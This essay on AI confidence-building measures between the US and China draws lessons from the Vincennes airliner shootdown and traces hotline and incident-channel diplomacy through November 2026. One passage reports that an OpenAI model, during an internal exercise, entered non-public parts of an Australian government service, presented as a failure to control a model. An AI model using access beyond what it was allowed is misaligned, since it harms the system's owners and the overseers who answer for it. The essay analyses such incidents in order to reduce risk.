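Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, the ship might not have fired. That nearly reverses the authors' lesson, since the crew trusted one another over the machine. But they trusted one stray signal too much, and the equipment's design made that mistake easier. The listening equipment did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator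 had selected, and the large screens did not show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that the makers had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement.

The inquiry also complicates the story of the Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of its course and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and then turned his attention to another plane. Some of his crew thought the first aircraft was civilian. Carlson later criticised the Vincennes as too aggressive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. His criticism supports the authors' view of the Vincennes commander's conduct, although Fogarty found no negligence.

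The American military was investigating itself, and Time reported that Navy leaders had feared for Aegis's reputation. But the finding that the plane was climbing rests on the ship's data tapes, and witnesses on the Sides also reported a climb.

Hotlines were among the workshop's measures, but one between Washington and Tehran would have been too slow to prevent the shooting. A direct link between warships and air traffic controllers might have worked. The Vincennes broadcast warnings on emergency frequencies, but the pilot was probably talking to controllers and not listening to those frequencies. The controllers either did not hear the warnings or did not pass them on. Fogarty recommended that the Navy continue working with controllers on identification and communications.

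Incident sharing could have helped before and after the attack. The inquiry's exhibits include an American embassy's apology over an incident involving a British airliner, and other crews and airlines could learn from such an event. In the first public account after the attack, Crowe described the plane as diving outside its normal air corridor, when it was climbing inside it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. This may have been an honest mistake, but Iran would have had good reason to think it was a lie. A shared report needs to be backed by recorded data, which take time to analyse.

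The airliner's signal was genuine, but it did not reassure the crew because a hostile aircraft could have sent the same kind of signal. Watermarks on AI content have the same weakness if an enemy can copy them.

Exercises might have helped more. Fogarty recommended that some of the drones in live missile exercises imitate airliners, so that crews could practise telling airliners from attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also planned to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests. The United States could take all these steps without Iran's agreement.

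## Would rival states use such measures, and what has happened since 2023?

A navy can change its own displays and training without a rival's cooperation, but a hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, the month of the workshop, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States. Shoker and colleagues cite the refusal as evidence that having a hotline does not guarantee that rivals will talk.

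### Why China refused the call

The explanations in the proceedings come from researchers whose views appeared in the *Christian Science Monitor* the following month. Some thought the PLA saw CBMs and openness as a disadvantage, and as a way of normalising "increasingly brazen behavior". The reasoning is presumably that if a hotline makes close encounters less dangerous, American ships and aircraft have less reason to stay away from China's coast. Another researcher said that American officers learn to value avoiding escalation, while people in the Chinese system try to avoid blame for mistakes and do not want to take bad news to their superiors.

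These explanations call for different remedies. An officer who fears blame might answer if both governments had agreed beforehand on who may pick up and what that person may say. But if Chinese leaders deliberately stay silent because they think some danger keeps American forces at a distance, a better procedure won't make them answer.

Shoker and colleagues answer that if a hotline needs states to share a view of the risks, other measures could build that view. They expect joint red teaming, table-top exercises and incident sharing to supply evidence about those risks and to show each state that taking part does not weaken its security. The workshop participants also wanted research into how policymakers in different countries see the dangers of foundation models.

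The order makes sense, but it doesn't explain how the first step would happen. The authors concede that even simulation exercises can be hard to organise where trust is low, and a military that finds danger useful has little reason to join an exercise meant to reduce it. Unofficial meetings, which the authors also suggest, are a more realistic start because participants do not commit their governments to anything.

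They add that the Cold War hotline connected two superpowers, but in a world with three major military powers, one could exploit crisis messages between the other two.

### Disclosures that a rival cannot check

A state may also take part and mislead the others. System cards are vulnerable to this because outsiders often have no access to the model a card describes. Many cards report tests of the base model, the version before the developer trains it further to be safer and more helpful, but the public usually gets the later version. An outside tester could therefore fail to reproduce an honest card's results and would have trouble telling it from a dishonest one. Governments have reasons to exaggerate a model's abilities, which may deter a rival, or to understate them, which may keep the rival from responding.

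Watermarks on text are even weaker than those on images, since paraphrasing can remove them. Provenance records are harder to undermine, but somebody has to attach them. The workshop proceedings note that states sometimes prefer a technology because others cannot trace its use.

They propose supporting system cards with collaborative red teaming, so that a rival need not rely on the developer's word. This would help, but it wouldn't remove all doubt. Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong place, or the armed forces may be using a different version. A company would also have to let a rival country's experts examine a valuable product.

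The examples in "Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" do not show that rival states would agree to such measures. The public test at the DEF CON conference involved mostly American companies. Locked Shields, the cyber exercise, drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022, but a NATO centre runs it.

### What a powerful state would gain

Workshop participants proposed rewarding states that accept monitoring and verification. These states would first get access to AI testing facilities, then to shared data, along with subsidies to help their startups use the facilities. The authors admit that this may not tempt the United States or China, whose rivalry causes the most concern, because both already have plenty of data. Weaker states might want the rewards but suspect that the measures would lock in their disadvantage.

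The same problem affects the workshop's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Shoker and colleagues do not explain their doubts about an "IAEA for AI". One reason for doubt is that inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, while anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Another is that nuclear inspections are part of a bargain in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI agency would have much less to offer Washington and Beijing.

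Participants also proposed more modest steps, such as governments adding offices to existing bodies like the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. For incidents, they suggested something like the computer emergency response teams that many countries already have, which collect reports of cyberattacks and help deal with them. This is a better model for a voluntary measure because a response team relies on its members' reports and doesn't have to inspect their laboratories.

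### American and Chinese talks, 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched. The Americans sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The workshop's participants had worried about a knowledge gap between technologists and policymakers within each country, and in Geneva the same gap existed between the two delegations.

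That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the next round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It resembles the pledge that Horowitz and Scharre listed in 2021 and that an American commission recommended soon afterwards. The workshop had concentrated on exchanging information, but the two rivals first agreed on a promise about how they would use AI, which neither could check.

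Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped to run it survived the change of administration in Washington. When talks resumed in 2026, trade and finance officials led them. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) describes a September meeting between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI in their trade consultations and said it would follow up through those consultations.

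### The September agreement

After Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both passages on AI, which are only three sentences long.

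| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

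The texts match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. The main difference is that the US text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference may be harmless, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting the failure of an ordinary chatbot could argue that the term did not cover it.

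The Chinese list also records a separate commitment by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This is closer to the problem of February 2023, when a military call went unanswered. The AI channel came out of the trade talks, and the published texts do not explain how it would connect with the armed forces.

Lonergan judges the agreement as a set of CBMs because it would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. On this reading, Washington and Beijing chose the kind of measure that the workshop favoured. But neither the two official texts nor Lonergan's account connects their choice to the workshop, and proposals for AI hotlines predate the workshop.

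The Institute for Security and Technology, where one of the workshop's authors worked in 2023, published an early assessment, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026). The three wrote on 25 September, hours before the White House released its list, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They knew of the American plan for an incident line, and in their title they urge Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The balloon episode supports them, because by the time Austin called, it was too late to start such a habit.

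#### A hotline or an incident report?

The workshop proposed crisis hotlines and incident sharing as separate measures, and the September channel could turn out to be either. A hotline lets a worried government ask a question, while incident sharing relies on the government or company whose system failed to come forward. Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). His description mostly fits incident sharing, but with the speed of a hotline. It is unclear from the published texts whether China could also use the channel to ask why an American drone had changed course.

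The channel is also narrower than the workshop's version of incident sharing, in which companies would take part and a third party might collect the reports. A bilateral channel is simpler to set up and needs no new institution. But companies are usually the first to know that their models have misbehaved, so an American official can warn the Chinese government only after a company has told the US government.

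### What counts as an incident?

The workshop's participants did not say how serious a dangerous ability or a case of misuse had to be before anyone should report it, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Public databases offered limited help because, in April 2023, they consisted mainly of cases that journalists had uncovered.

Three years later, the two governments had made no visible progress on the question. EconoTimes reported on 17 November 2026 that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents each side should report, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

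A case from that June shows how this could happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI explained what had happened.

Suppose instead that the model had entered a Chinese government system. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from an American company's computers and would not know whether a person had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But OpenAI would first have to notice the intrusion and report it, and an American official would have to judge it serious enough to pass on, even though it had done no known damage and would embarrass the United States. That decision would be easier if the two countries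 had agreed on a rule, for example that each must report any case in which a model enters a computer system in the other country without permission, whatever the damage.

The workshop left cyber risks to other forums, but this case would be hard to leave out. It began as a failure to control a model and would look like a cyberattack to the country affected.

Other categories would be harder to agree on. Lonergan notes that Beijing also judges AI risks by whether they threaten the regime and the Communist Party. Chinese officials might therefore want to count it as harm when an American model spreads political material banned in China, which Washington would probably regard as free speech. The two governments would be more likely to agree on a short list of technical failures than on a general definition of harm.

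Some Chinese scholars also favour a narrow approach. One, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and warns that others could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The scholar recommends technical exchanges on safety tests, joint or parallel scenario exercises, talks on terminology, and communication about incidents. Parallel exercises, in which each country would presumably rehearse the same crisis separately, would require less trust than joint ones. The scholar's list overlaps heavily with the workshop's, which is useful evidence because nobody from a Chinese institution co-wrote the proceedings, though it does not show what the PLA would accept.

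### The November meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary did not list these topics. The workshop had similarly suggested that states share how they test AI systems without revealing the systems themselves, which is a smaller step than joint red teaming.

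It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not announced a date for one. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, so it does not show whether the channel was working.

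The American account went further. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they had extended the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said the promise covered "any military decisions", and later only the launch of a "major military operation". A ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile would fall under the first version but probably not the second.

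Xinhua's account contains no such military promise. The Chinese side may have agreed to it privately, or Bessent may have read more into Xi's general remark than Xi intended. Either way, a promise that only one side describes does little to reassure anyone. It could even cause the kind of misunderstanding the talks are supposed to prevent, if American commanders expected restraint that their Chinese counterparts did not know about.

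The talks also depend on wider US–China relations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to better relations. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt it just when the two governments need to explain an accident to each other. The link to trade also has an advantage, because trade officials have many reasons to keep meeting, while the PLA has shown that it may not respond.

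Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the promise on military AI, but said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing that lead. Both governments have so far accepted measures that leave them free to compete, much as the workshop expected. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
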